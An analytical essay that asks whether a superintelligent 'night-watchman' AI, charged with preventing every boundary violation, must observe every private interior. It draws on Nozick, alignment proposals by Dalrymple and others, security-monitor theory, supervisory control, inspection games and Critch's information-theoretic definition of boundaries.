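# Must an AI that guarantees inviolable boundaries watch everything?

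## The night-watchman AI and the argument that it must watch everyone

A night-watchman AI is a proposed superintelligent system, far more capable than any human, whose only duty is to stop people, states and other AIs from violating one another's boundaries. It would not run the economy or decide what a good life is. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend, have proposed several versions since 2022, partly because "protect everyone's boundaries" looks easier to specify than "do what is good for humanity". Such a system is an enforcer, meaning an agent with the duty and the power to stop others from violating boundaries.

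People can do wrong in private, so an enforcer that tries to stop every violation seems to need to watch every private space, including those it has committed to protect.

### Nozick's minimal state

The name comes from political philosophy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued that if individuals have strong rights, a state may do very little. He adopted the "night-watchman state" from classical liberal theory. Such a state only protects all its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, and enforces contracts. It may not force some citizens to help others or forbid activities for people's own good. Nozick held that any more extensive state violates people's rights.

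This watchman protects everyone, whether or not they can pay. Nozick contrasts it with an "ultraminimal state", which also monopolises force (except in immediate self-defence) but protects only those who have bought a protection policy. The AI versions keep both the universal coverage and the monopoly. The monopoly exposes them to the anarchist's complaint, described in an introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2023), that a person has no recourse if her sole protector violates her rights.

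The state watchman does not promise a world without crime, though. It forbids certain acts and punishes the people it catches. Nozick works out when the threat of being caught is too weak. Let $p$ be the probability of catching the offender and $G$ the offender's gain. Let $C$ be the compensation due to the victim beyond the return of whatever is left of the loot, $D$ the personal cost of arrest and trial, and $E$ the cost of the investigation and trial, which the offender must also pay. Prospects for deterrence look dim when

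$$p \times (C + D + E) < (1 - p) \times G.$$

If the police catch one burglar in five, a calculating burglar breaks even only when he loses four times as much by being caught as he gains by getting away. The state can add penalties to increase that loss, but Nozick thinks a penalty high enough to eliminate a crime altogether would be unacceptably high. He remarks in passing that prohibiting an act "does not guarantee its noncommission". A state can tolerate some violations, but the AI enforcer's guarantee means that no violation will occur, not just that violations will be rare or punished.

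### Dalrymple's singleton

In August 2022 David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher who writes as davidad, sketched a "night watchman Singleton". A singleton is a single agent so powerful that no rival can challenge it. Nozick gave his watchman a list of functions, but Dalrymple scored his by the minimum, over all citizens, of how far others violate their boundaries and how far they fall short of a baseline of resources.

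For citizen $i$, write $v_i$ for the extent of the violations and $s_i$ for the shortfall in resources, with zero meaning none. Since both are bad, they count as negatives, and one way to write the score of a whole world is

$$U = \min_i \, [-(v_i + s_i)].$$

(Taking the worse of the two terms, instead of adding them, would also fit the description.) A world gets the best possible score, zero, only if nobody suffers any violation and nobody lives below the baseline.

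The argument depends on judging outcomes by the minimum across citizens rather than the average. If a burglar robs one of ten citizens and leaves the other nine untouched, the average falls by a tenth of the harm, but the minimum falls by all of it, and no improvement in the other nine lives can raise it again. Using the minimum also affects what the enforcer has to know. A sample of a thousand people can be enough to estimate an average, but it is a poor guide to the minimum because it may miss the one person held captive in a cellar.

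The resources term takes the singleton beyond Nozick, who would not let a state tax some citizens to bring others up to a baseline. Dalrymple went on to develop the boundary term. In a January 2023 comment, collected in Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Dalrymple named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his current favourite goal for a powerful AI. He thought it far less ambitious than "human values". For example, according to an explanation of Dalrymple's plans by Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin, which Lakin excerpts, an AI that keeps to boundaries could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics. It probably could not prevent deaths from cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary, and intervening there would conflict with preserving that boundary.

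### What counts as a boundary

Dalrymple was drawing on Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who in 2022 began a series of posts on the concept. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, reproduces Critch's informal definition: a boundary is the "approximate causal separation of regions" in physical space or in some abstract space such as cyberspace. Roughly, what lies on one side has only limited influence on what lies on the other. Critch's examples run from the microscopic to the geopolitical:

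- a cell membrane
- a person's skin
- the fence around a family's yard
- a firewall around a local computer network
- a lasting separation between two social groups
- a national border

These boundaries nest. A cell sits inside a skin, the skin inside a fence, and the fence inside a border, so an assault in a family home crosses one boundary that lies inside another.

Critch warns that by "boundary" he does not mean just any constraint or social norm. Breaking a rule like "No shoes in the house" doesn't violate a boundary in his sense. Lakin often says "membrane" instead to avoid that confusion.

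Nozick describes a line around each individual that encloses an area in "moral space", and he cites Locke's view that the individual's natural rights determine where this line runs. Critch's boundaries, by contrast, are supposed to exist in the causal structure of the world before anyone decides who has a right to what. The two kinds of boundary need not coincide, since an unfenced moor, for example, has a legal boundary but hardly any causal one.

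Nozick adds consent, which the AI enforcer cannot do without. He writes, "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." A crossing is any passage through a boundary, and a violation is a crossing that the boundary's holder has not agreed to. Surgery is the standard example. One reader of Lakin's compilation objected that surgeons intrude on their patients' boundaries and are right to do so. The reply was that there is no conflict when the patient has consented, although consent does not always cancel a violation. A protected domain is whatever lies inside a boundary that the enforcer has promised to keep inviolate. The interior is what goes on inside that domain, which Critch calls the "viscera" in his mathematical treatment.

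### Later watchmen with less to guard

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025), the alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposed an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would keep the peace between nations, mainly by preventing invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences. It would leave one-off murders to ordinary states. After writing the piece, Neyman learned that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, under nearly the same name.

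The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, followed in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the watchman is a side matter. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan's main recommendation is an international deal, with a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, that would delay superintelligence to 2040. A supplement on space governance suggests that every probe sent to colonise another star system might have to carry a nightwatchman ASI to keep the colony from seizing resources that belong to others.

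That suggestion is the starting point of *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an essay that the research group Forethought published in August 2026. The group would put an unchallengeable enforcer in every inhabited star system to uphold a universal code that requires respect for property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. The inhabitants would govern themselves in everything else.

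So none of the later watchmen has to stop a street robbery or a beating. Preventing "every violation" is the job of Dalrymple's singleton, whose score drops if even one citizen suffers one. But Forethought does ask for "100% reliability", which the argument also needs. A footnote in its essay explains that this means the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole of the future, should be far below one.

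### Five premises

Combine Dalrymple's breadth with Forethought's reliability and the result is an enforcer that guarantees everybody's boundaries against everything. The argument that no such enforcer can keep its word goes like this:

1. The enforcer promises that nobody will violate any boundary.
2. To prevent a violation, the enforcer must detect it before it happens or while it is happening.
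3. People prepare or commit some violations inside protected domains.
4. So the enforcer must observe those interiors.
5. Observing an interior without consent is itself a violation.

It follows that the enforcer cannot keep its promise.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines ideas from the works above, which mostly address other questions. Each premise needs some explanation.

The argument produces a contradiction only if "nobody" in the promise includes the enforcer. Otherwise, the enforcer could spy on everyone without breaking the promise. The promise is also a guarantee, which makes it stronger than anything Dalrymple claims for his own programme, where he leaves some slack. In a December 2022 plan, which Lakin excerpts, he conjectures that the world's future course has features that, if all held near zero, would imply a high probability of "existential safety", and that getting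 them to zero is feasible, again with high probability. He hoped that Critch's work on boundaries would supply these features.

The argument requires timely detection because the AI must prevent violations, not just punish them. Forethought argues that if an aggressor conquers a galaxy, the galaxy's neighbours may not hear of it for millions of years and may then prefer not to get involved, so prevention is the only enforcement left. News travels faster on Earth, but a guarantee still requires prevention there, because solving a murder within an hour doesn't undo it.

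The third premise covers two different situations. In the first, someone cultures a pathogen in a spare room to release it on a train, so the preparation happens inside a protected domain and the victims are outside it. In the second, a parent beats a child in the kitchen, so both the act and the victim are inside. Neyman touches on the first when he calls an invasion easy to observe and bioterrorism a little trickier. Forethought gives a more exotic example of how hard it can be to tell from the outside what is happening inside. Two parties in different galaxies agree that one will spend resources on "hedonium" (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) and that the other will, in exchange, run digital copies of the first. Computers doing either job would plausibly look about the same from space, so neither party could easily tell whether the other was cheating.

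The argument for observing the insides of homes relies on both of these claims, and it extends the surveillance from some households to all of them. Only a few households ever contain a pathogen or a beaten child. If nothing visible from the street distinguishes them, an enforcer that has to find them all must look inside the other houses too. Neyman accepts that his watchman will have to observe the world in enough detail to keep the peace, though he wants the surveillance to be minimally intrusive.

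The least familiar premise is that observing is itself a violation, since most people picture a boundary violation as a blow or a break-in. Lakin supports the premise by dividing an agent's boundary into two parts, the unique ability to observe certain things and the unique ability to control certain things, which he likens to read and write privileges on a computer. A watcher who never touches anything leaves the agent's write privileges intact, but the agent loses its exclusive read privileges, which on this account are half of the boundary. Forethought does not call the surveillance in its own scheme a violation, but it concedes that the scheme is plausibly incompatible with some conceptions of privacy.

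The premise counts a crossing as a violation only if it happens "without consent," so someone who invites the watchman in suffers no violation. But the guarantee covers every citizen, including anyone who refuses to let it in.

If the enforcer looks inside such a refuser's house anyway, the looking itself breaks its promise. If it stays out, there may never be a violation inside, but it has no grounds for promising that beforehand. The argument therefore doesn't require an actual crime in her house, only the possibility of one that can't be detected from outside.

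Nozick faced a similar objection. He opens his book by taking seriously the anarchist claim that a state must violate individuals' rights in keeping its monopoly on force and protecting everyone in its territory, and is therefore intrinsically immoral. That claim concerns what the state forces or forbids people to do, while the objection to the AI enforcer concerns what it sees. Nozick answered by describing how a minimal state could grow out of anarchy without violating anyone's rights. A defender of the AI enforcer who accepts the rest of the argument would similarly need to describe how it could learn enough about what happens inside every boundary without violating that boundary.

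## What preventing every violation requires the enforcer to observe

Two premises of the argument are that the enforcer must detect a violation in time to prevent it, and that it must observe the inside of protected domains, because some violations begin there. Computer scientists and control engineers have studied small versions of this problem for decades, with files and factory machines in place of homes. Their results support a weaker claim than the second premise.

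### A check on every access

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Any of them might write a program to get at secrets they weren't cleared to see. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". If Alice's row has only "read" in the payroll column, her programs can read the payroll but not change it.

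Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that it operate on every access, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell system of the time did not meet these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended the check whenever the operating system did something on the user's behalf, such as reading from a device. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check.

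This monitor inspects rather little, even though it checks every request without exception. It checks who is asking, what they are asking for and how they want to use it. It doesn't have to read the payroll or follow what Alice's program does inside its own memory. A night watchman built this way would check everybody at every door in the city and never look into a room. It would catch burglars but miss a parent who beats a child in the kitchen, because nobody there has used a door they had no right to use.

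Even an enforcer that only watches doors needs a lot of information about people. Anderson's scheme assumes that the system can positively identify all its users at all times, which in a city would mean knowing who everyone is at every door they use.

Anderson also doubted that anyone could prove a system secure by testing it. "Tiger teams", whose job was to break into computer systems, had succeeded in every attempt he knew of. But he argued that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, because there might be flaws the team hadn't found. Similarly, a long record without a known violation would not prove that an enforcer prevents every violation.

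### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond a monitor even if it sees every step. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program as it runs and halt it when it is about to break a rule. They can't see the program's future or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is what computer scientists call a safety property, which roughly means "this bad thing never happens". A safety property meets three conditions:

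- One can judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

One of his examples is the rule "send no messages after reading a file". The monitor for this rule has to store only whether the program has read a file. If the program has read one, the monitor halts it at its next attempt to send a message.

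"Nobody enters a house without the householder's consent" is a safety property too, provided that giving consent counts as an event in the history. The entry happens at a definite moment and a later apology doesn't undo it. But Dalrymple's singleton also has to keep every citizen above a baseline of resources, which it can't do just by halting people. To keep everyone fed, it would have to supply food as well as stop theft. Schneider describes a similar case in which a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make him deliver, because he can always do nothing.

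A secrecy rule, which limits what outsiders can infer, fails the first condition because whether one run leaks information depends on what would have happened in others. Suppose a burglar sees a light in a window. If the light is on a timer, he learns nothing, but if the family switches it on only when they are at home, he learns that they are in. A monitor watching that evening would observe the same events in both cases, so it can't enforce "outsiders learn nothing about who is at home" exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "keep the curtains closed". So if learning about an interior counts as a violation, an enforcer that can only watch and halt must also forbid some harmless things to prevent it.

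Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one. The strictest rule forbids every run, which prevents all violations but makes the system useless.

Some safety properties still can't be enforced. Schneider gave the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The breach happens when the clock ticks, and no monitor can stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this into the theory by separating the events an enforcer can stop from those it can only observe. On this account, a rule is enforceable only if every breach comes about through a step the enforcer can stop. An enforcer can refuse a login, so it can enforce "after a failure, no login for three time units", but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of every request".

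More exactly, timely detection means that the enforcer has to recognise a violation no later than the last step it can still stop. If someone releases a pathogen on a train, that step may be opening the vial, since the air then spreads the pathogen. In a stabbing, it comes a fraction of a second before the blade lands.

### Histories that look alike

Schneider's monitor sees every step, but some enforcers miss steps, as a watchman in the street misses what people agree to in the kitchen. Supervisory control, a branch of control engineering that dates from the early 1980s, covers such enforcers. In a factory, for example, a supervisor follows the sequence of events and can disable some of them, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. Its sensors don't detect every event.

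A supervisor that allows exactly the sequences a rule permits exists if and only if the rule is controllable and observable. Lin and Wonham showed this in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). Wonham, Cai and Rudie, in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018), also credit Cieslak and colleagues, who published in 1988 as well. A rule is controllable if no event beyond the supervisor's control can turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. Observability bears directly on how much the enforcer must see.

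Let $L$ be the set of all histories that can physically happen, and let $K$ be the set of those the rule permits, including unfinished ones. For a history $s$, write $P(s)$ for what the supervisor sees of it, which is $s$ with the unobservable events deleted. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call two histories "lookalike" if $P(s) = P(s')$. The rule is observable if, for every lookalike pair and every possible next event $\sigma$,

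$$s\sigma \in K, \quad s' \in K, \quad s'\sigma \in L \quad \Rightarrow \quad s'\sigma \in K.$$

If two permitted histories look the same to the enforcer and the rule allows some next step after one of them, the rule must also allow that step after the other, unless the step is impossible there.

An exact supervisor needs this because its decision can depend only on what it has seen, so it must give the same answer after both histories. If one history calls for "yes" and the other for "no", either answer is wrong in one of the two cases. If no such conflict ever arises and the rule is controllable, the supervisor can avoid every mistake by allowing a step whenever some permitted history that fits what it has seen allows that step.

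Even a superintelligent enforcer couldn't distinguish between two histories that leave identical evidence. It could draw conclusions from evidence a human guard would ignore, such as footprints, purchases or a tone of voice, but in the model that counts as observing more events.

### A guest or a burglar

Suppose an enforcer watches a street and can lock any front door on it. The rule permits someone to enter a house only if the householder has invited them. Three events matter: the householder *invites* someone, a person *arrives*, and that person *enters*. The invitation happens inside the house, where the enforcer can't observe it.

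The guest's history so far is "invite, arrive", and the burglar's is "arrive". Both are permitted, because standing on a doorstep is not a violation. The enforcer can't see the invitation, so it observes only "arrive" in both cases. When the person reaches for the door, the rule allows the guest to enter but not the burglar. The enforcer has to treat them alike, so no enforcer with this view can apply the rule exactly. It must observe more, forbid more than the rule does, or miss some violations.

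The enforcer needs only one further fact, whether the householder has invited this person, and it could learn that without listening to every conversation in the house. She could send it the guest's name herself, much as if she filled in the column for her own house in Anderson's table. This would fail if a burglar forced her at knifepoint to send his name. A forced invitation would look the same to the enforcer as a free one, so it would need a further sign to tell them apart, such as a code word for duress. Each repair like this adds one distinction for the enforcer to observe, but none of them obviously requires a camera in the living room.

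The enforcer could forbid more by banning all visits, which would keep out guests as well as burglars. Basin and colleagues call stopping every forbidden run "soundness" and stopping no permitted run "transparency". A ban on visits keeps soundness by giving up transparency. It is also a strange way to protect a householder's boundary, since the enforcer now decides whether she may have guests.

There may be no single mildest ban that works. Suppose the enforcer knows of every invitation, but the householder can withdraw one in private. The enforcer then can't tell whether a visitor's invitation still stands. It could prevent violations by banning either visits or withdrawals, but neither ban is milder than the other, because each allows something the other forbids. Allowing both would make violations possible again. Wonham and colleagues describe the general result that under partial observation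 there need not be a single least restrictive solution.

Cai and colleagues avoid this problem with a more cautious test called relative observability. It compares histories that look the same to the enforcer, drawing them from a fixed set that includes some the new, stricter rule would forbid. With this test, there is always a largest acceptable rule. If the fixed set for the house is everything the original rule permitted, that largest rule is the ban on visits, which lets householders change their minds but not have anyone round.

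An enforcer that accepts missing some violations can let people act unchecked, though someone will occasionally commit a violation. Ordinary societies choose a version of this, but an enforcer that has promised to prevent every violation can't.

Under the formula, a conflict also requires that the forbidden step be physically possible, so making that step impossible avoids the conflict without a choice among the three. If the door opens only from the inside and nobody can force it, an uninvited person can't enter, and the enforcer doesn't need to know who is outside. The guarantee then depends on the door. Similarly, Schneider points out that a program proved unable to break the rule needs no monitor while it runs, though no general method can determine whether every program is able to break it.

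An invited guest may steal the silver, so the enforcer must do more than check who comes in. It can't stop the theft by turning him away, because the rule lets him enter even if he plans to steal. It has to act at a later step that it can still stop, perhaps when he leaves, and by then it must be able to tell whether his bag contains the householder's silver. It doesn't need to know whether he spent the evening playing chess or poker, because the rule doesn't depend on that.

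### How rare a miss must be

Real evidence comes in degrees, although so far we have treated two histories as either looking identical or not. A nervous man with a crowbar is probably not a dinner guest, but he might be a friend who has come to fix the shed. The enforcer will sometimes be wrong, and a guarantee limits how often that can happen.

Suppose there are a billion protected domains and 100,000 attempted violations a year. These are invented figures, and lenient ones if the rule covers every burglary and assault. Let "never" mean fewer than 0.01 expected misses in 1,000 years, or roughly a 1% chance of even one. (The reliability standard that Forethought sets is at least as demanding.) If the enforcer misses a fraction $m$ of attempts, then

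$$100{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times m < 0.01,$$

so $m$ must be below $10^{-10}$, or one in ten billion.

An enforcer held to this standard can't rely on sampling. If 100 million attempts over 1,000 years are spread evenly across a billion domains, each domain gets 0.1 attempts on average. An enforcer that doesn't observe one of those domains should expect 0.1 misses there, which is already ten times the allowance. The argument from the pathogen in the spare room was therefore right that the enforcer can't leave out any domain where a violation is possible.

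No one could confirm such a miss rate by waiting, either. By a common statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below $m$ takes about $3/m$ trials without a failure. Here that is 30 billion attempts, or 300,000 years' worth. Simulated attacks would go faster, but the result would depend on whether the simulation includes the attack someone eventually thinks of. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but burglars learn from one another, and a method that works once will attract more people to use it. Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies to both real and simulated attempts.

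The enforcer must also avoid accusing the innocent. Suppose it raises a false alarm about a given domain on only one day in a million. A billion domains then produce 1,000 false alarms a day, or 365,000 a year. Even if the enforcer catches practically all of the 100,000 real attempts, about 78% of its alarms are false:

$$\frac{365{,}000}{365{,}000 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.78.$$

If the enforcer looks inside whenever an alarm goes off, it looks into 1,000 innocent households every day. Reducing false alarms to 1% of all alarms would require a rate of about one false alarm per household every 360 million days.

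With a given test, an inspector can miss fewer violations only by raising more false alarms. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models inspections with this trade-off. Its curve runs from a test that raises no false alarms but misses every violation to one that catches every violation but flags everyone. These ends correspond to the earlier options of accepting misses and banning all visits, and the curve adds every mixture in between.

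Only better evidence can reduce both missed violations and false alarms at once. Suppose the enforcer reduces everything it sees of a household in a day to a single suspicion score, and the scores of innocent and guilty households follow bell curves of equal width. To miss only one violation in ten billion and raise false alarms on only one day in a million, the two averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. For comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by about two. A view from the street would have to be extraordinarily informative to separate the households that well, which is the strongest argument for looking inside.

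### Deterrence needs far less

Nozick's state manages without such numbers because it threatens punishment. The theory of inspection games covers the mathematics of how much checking a threat requires. *Inspection Games* (1995), by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, traces the theory to work on arms control in the 1960s. In these games, an inspector wants another party to keep a rule, but that party would gain by breaking it undetected.

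In the simplest model in Avenhaus, a person who keeps the rule gets 0. A violator gains $d$ if the inspector misses the violation and loses $b$ if the inspector detects it. With $\beta$ for the probability of a miss, breaking the rule is a losing bet when

$$-b(1-\beta) + d\beta < 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad \beta < \frac{1}{1 + d/b}.$$

Nozick's calculating burglar makes the same comparison, in different notation. If the violator gains 1 when undetected and loses 99 when caught, the threshold for $\beta$ is 0.99, so the inspector can miss almost 99% of violations and still make them unattractive. If a check always uncovers any violation present, checking just over 1% of cases at random is enough. In a world of a billion homes, that leaves nearly 990 million unvisited in each round.

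The checks have to be unpredictable. Avenhaus discusses a 1997 newspaper report that fines from ticket inspections in Munich covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. In his model, fines should exactly cover the cost of checking. He suggests that they fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors before the inspectors can check their tickets.

The same model shows why sampling usually leaves some cheating. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and checking a passenger costs €1.50 (the figures are made up). In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the company checks 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of all passengers travel without paying. If everybody paid, the company would save money by stopping the checks, and then people would stop paying.

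An inspector can do better by committing itself in public. Avenhaus analyses a version with false alarms in which the inspector always inspects and credibly announces how sensitive its test will be. If the test is sensitive enough, the other party keeps the rule. An AI enforcer might be well placed to make such an announcement if anyone could verify its settings. But a sensitive test would still produce false alarms, which weaken the deterrent because people who may be accused anyway gain less from staying honest.

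Deterrence doesn't work on someone who doesn't care about punishment. As $b$ shrinks towards zero, so does the highest miss rate that still deters. An attacker who expects to die in the attack, or who is too drunk or angry to think about the consequences, may act on any chance of success. If one person in a million is like this, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 of them. Dalrymple's singleton scores a world by its worst-off citizen, so it can't ignore their victims just because there are few of them.

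Deterrence can still help an enforcer that must also prevent violations. If the threat of punishment cut attempts from 100,000 a year to 100, the tolerable miss rate would rise from one in ten billion to one in ten million. But there would be as many false alarms as before, because those come from innocent households. With 365,000 false alarms and 100 real ones, 99.97% of alarms would be false. The people who still made attempts would also tend to be the hardest to deter, and perhaps the best prepared.

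### What the enforcer has to see

For a rule that the enforcer must apply exactly, premise 4 should require only that the enforcer can tell apart any two histories that call for opposite responses at a step it can stop.

Filtering out irrelevant events can greatly reduce what an enforcer must observe. Schneider gives the example of monitors that protect a computer's memory. In principle, such a monitor should be notified of every use of memory, millions of times over, but most uses don't affect what it will do next. The hardware can therefore be set to report only those that do. The hardware must still check every use, however, and anyone who corrupts this filter can defeat the monitor.

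Continuous observation may be unnecessary too. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyzes agreements with a "critical time", the longest that illegal activity can go undetected without defeating the agreement's aims. If growing a dangerous quantity of a pathogen takes at least two weeks and checks never miss it, weekly checks will find it in time. A beating has no such lead time, so an enforcer that must prevent one needs to be able to detect it at any moment.

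The list of distinctions can be very long, though, and it has to be complete. Schneider warns that even the rule about not sending messages after reading a file works only if whoever wrote it has identified every way the program could send one, and some may be hard to find. "Violate nobody's boundaries" covers far more than sending messages. So how much the enforcer must see depends heavily on how broad the rule is. Neyman's watchman, for example, has to distinguish an invasion from a military exercise, but can leave it to the police to distinguish guests from burglars.

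Even a broad rule doesn't require the enforcer to observe everything inside the protected domain. If the difference between a permitted history and a forbidden one is visible from outside in time to prevent the violation, the enforcer can stay outside. If it isn't, and the enforcer can neither make the violation impossible nor ban both histories, it needs information from inside that distinguishes them. In the spare room example, the enforcer has to learn whether the flask contains yeast for bread or a pathogen, but it doesn't have to read the letters on the desk.

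## Whether observing an interior crosses a boundary

The enforcer may need information from inside the house to learn whether the flask in the spare room holds yeast or a pathogen. According to premise 5, taking that information without consent is itself a violation. Lakin's comparison with read and write privileges makes the premise plausible but doesn't specify what counts as reading. Critch's mathematical definition of a boundary is more exact and measures inflow and outflow separately.

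### Critch's four-part world

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, starts from the complete state of the world at one moment, $W_t$. Time runs in steps, and each state depends only on the one before it, with some room for chance. For any living system, he divides the world into four parts:

- The viscera, $V$, are the system's interior.
- The active boundary, $A$, consists of the boundary features that the interior mainly controls. These are the system's actions.
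- The passive boundary, $P$, consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls. These are its perceptions.
- The environment, $E$, is everything else.

For a household, $V$ might be the people and things indoors, $P$ the letters that come through the door, $A$ the rubbish and parcels that go out, and $E$ the street and the rest of the universe. The four parts cover everything that matters without overlapping, but they needn't be separate regions of space.

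With a perfect boundary, the environment affects the interior only through perceptions, and the interior affects the environment only through actions. Critch calls a real boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates an inside from an outside, so that once the blanket is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Critch's is "directed" because it has one channel in and another out, and "approximate" because real boundaries leak.

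He measures the leaks with conditional mutual information, which is the amount by which learning $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$ for someone who already knows $Z$:

$$\text{Mut}(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z).$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, and each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Infiltration and exfiltration are then

$$\text{Infil} = \text{Agg}_{t}\ \text{Mut}\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big),$$

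$$\text{Exfil} = \text{Agg}_{t}\ \text{Mut}\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big).$$

"Agg" combines the values for all the time steps into one number, for example by taking their average or their maximum.

Infiltration is how much knowing the environment helps to predict the interior and actions a moment later, when the present interior, actions and perceptions are already known. An insult shouted across the street isn't infiltration, because it reaches its target through her ears, but a bullet is. Dalrymple made a similar distinction when he answered questions under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). He saw no fundamental difference between sound and contact, but said that ordinary speech uses the normal flow of information through the senses, while a sound loud enough to do damage does not.

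Exfiltration, the reverse, is how much knowing the interior helps someone predict the environment and perceptions a moment later, if they already know the current actions, perceptions and environment.

### A camera in the spare room

The enforcer is not part of the household, so it and its recordings belong to $E$. If it has a live camera in the spare room, those recordings depend directly on $V$, and a perfect boundary allows no such dependence. The camera therefore causes exfiltration even if it never changes anything in the room. Breaking in to install it would also be infiltration. A sensor that reads the room through the wall from the street might avoid the infiltration, but it would cause just as much exfiltration.

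Suppose the spare room can be in any of 1,024 states, all equally likely to someone outside, and that 10 of them are forbidden because they involve growing a pathogen. The house is otherwise sealed, and nothing the household does reveals the room's state. A camera that shows the room in full then leaks $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits.

Now replace the camera with a perfectly accurate alarm that sends out only whether the state is forbidden. The probability that it goes off is $p = 10/1{,}024$, or just under 1%, and the average leak is

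$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.065 + 0.014 = 0.079 \text{ bits},$$

less than a hundredth of what the camera leaks.

That average covers two very different outcomes. If the alarm stays silent, the enforcer can rule out only 10 of the 1,024 states and learns about 0.014 bits. If the alarm goes off, the enforcer can rule out 1,014 states and learns about 6.7 bits. It then knows only that the room is in one of the 10 forbidden states, not which one.

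Real violations would be much rarer than 1%. With the invented figures from before, 100,000 attempts a year spread over a billion domains, a perfect daily alarm would leak about six millionths of a bit per household per day on average, but about 22 bits whenever it went off. As violations get rarer, a day without an alarm reveals less and an alarm reveals more.

Critch leaves open how to aggregate exfiltration over time, and the choice matters for a guarantee. If the enforcer looks into the room on one day of the year, exfiltration is 10 bits by the maximum but only 0.027 bits by the daily average. An enforcer that has promised never to violate a boundary can hardly use the average. But even the maximum is taken only over time, and the mutual information at each step is still an average over everything that might have happened. A household whose alarm goes off therefore loses 6.7 bits while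 the measure is only 0.079. Dalrymple's singleton would need a measure that doesn't average over possible outcomes.

### Crossings that the holder has decided on

A night nurse sees a great deal of her patient without violating the patient's boundary. As an example of a harmless crossing, Critch describes two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. He gives each a decision rule, a function from its present interior, actions and perceptions to probabilities for its next interior and actions. If Alex doesn't interfere with Bailey's rule, and that rule leads Bailey to open up, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

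A hidden camera passes only half of this test. The householder's decision rule still works, because the camera has no effect on her, but she never decided to open anything. The camera interferes with what Critch calls the situation rule, the counterpart of the decision rule, which predicts the environment and the perceptions without using the interior. The situation rule works well exactly when exfiltration is zero. Critch thinks a living system needs both rules to stay roughly valid to survive, and he interprets the validity of the situation rule as the environment being hospitable enough. So on his account a large outflow is bad for the system itself, which supports premise 5.

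The householder can consent to observation in two ways, which count differently under the formulas. If she photographs the flask and sends the enforcer the picture, the information leaves through her actions, so there is no exfiltration. If she lets the enforcer install a camera, there is exfiltration whenever the camera shows something new, but it follows from her decision. Presumably this holds only while she would still decide that way, since her rule operates at every step, not just when the camera is installed.

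The formulas alone can't distinguish surgery from a stabbing, because both put a blade through the skin. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple worries that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon and the patient couldn't override it. His remedy, which he credits to Critch, is "boundary protocols" that would let people open their boundaries by agreement. Dalrymple considers this strictly better than his own current version, but he doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics. Premise 5 therefore depends on a notion of consent that nobody has formalised. An enforcer would also need a way to check that a particular person's consent is genuine.

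### What the measure leaves out

Exfiltration counts only the information that gets out beyond what the system's actions reveal. Suppose the spare room stays in the same state for a week and the householder's purchases that week identify the state exactly. An enforcer that reads her receipts learns all 10 bits, yet exfiltration is zero. Oddly, exfiltration would also be zero with a camera in the room, because the camera would reveal nothing about the room's state that her purchases don't.

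The measure also doesn't count the observation of anything already in the environment. Critch's variables describe everything in the world, not what an observer knows about it. If the sound of a quarrel carries into the street, it has entered $E$ even if no one hears it, and an enforcer that records it adds nothing to the leak. Critch says he may later discuss compressed versions of the variables that another organism could hold in its mind. Measuring what an enforcer learns would require something like these compressed variables.

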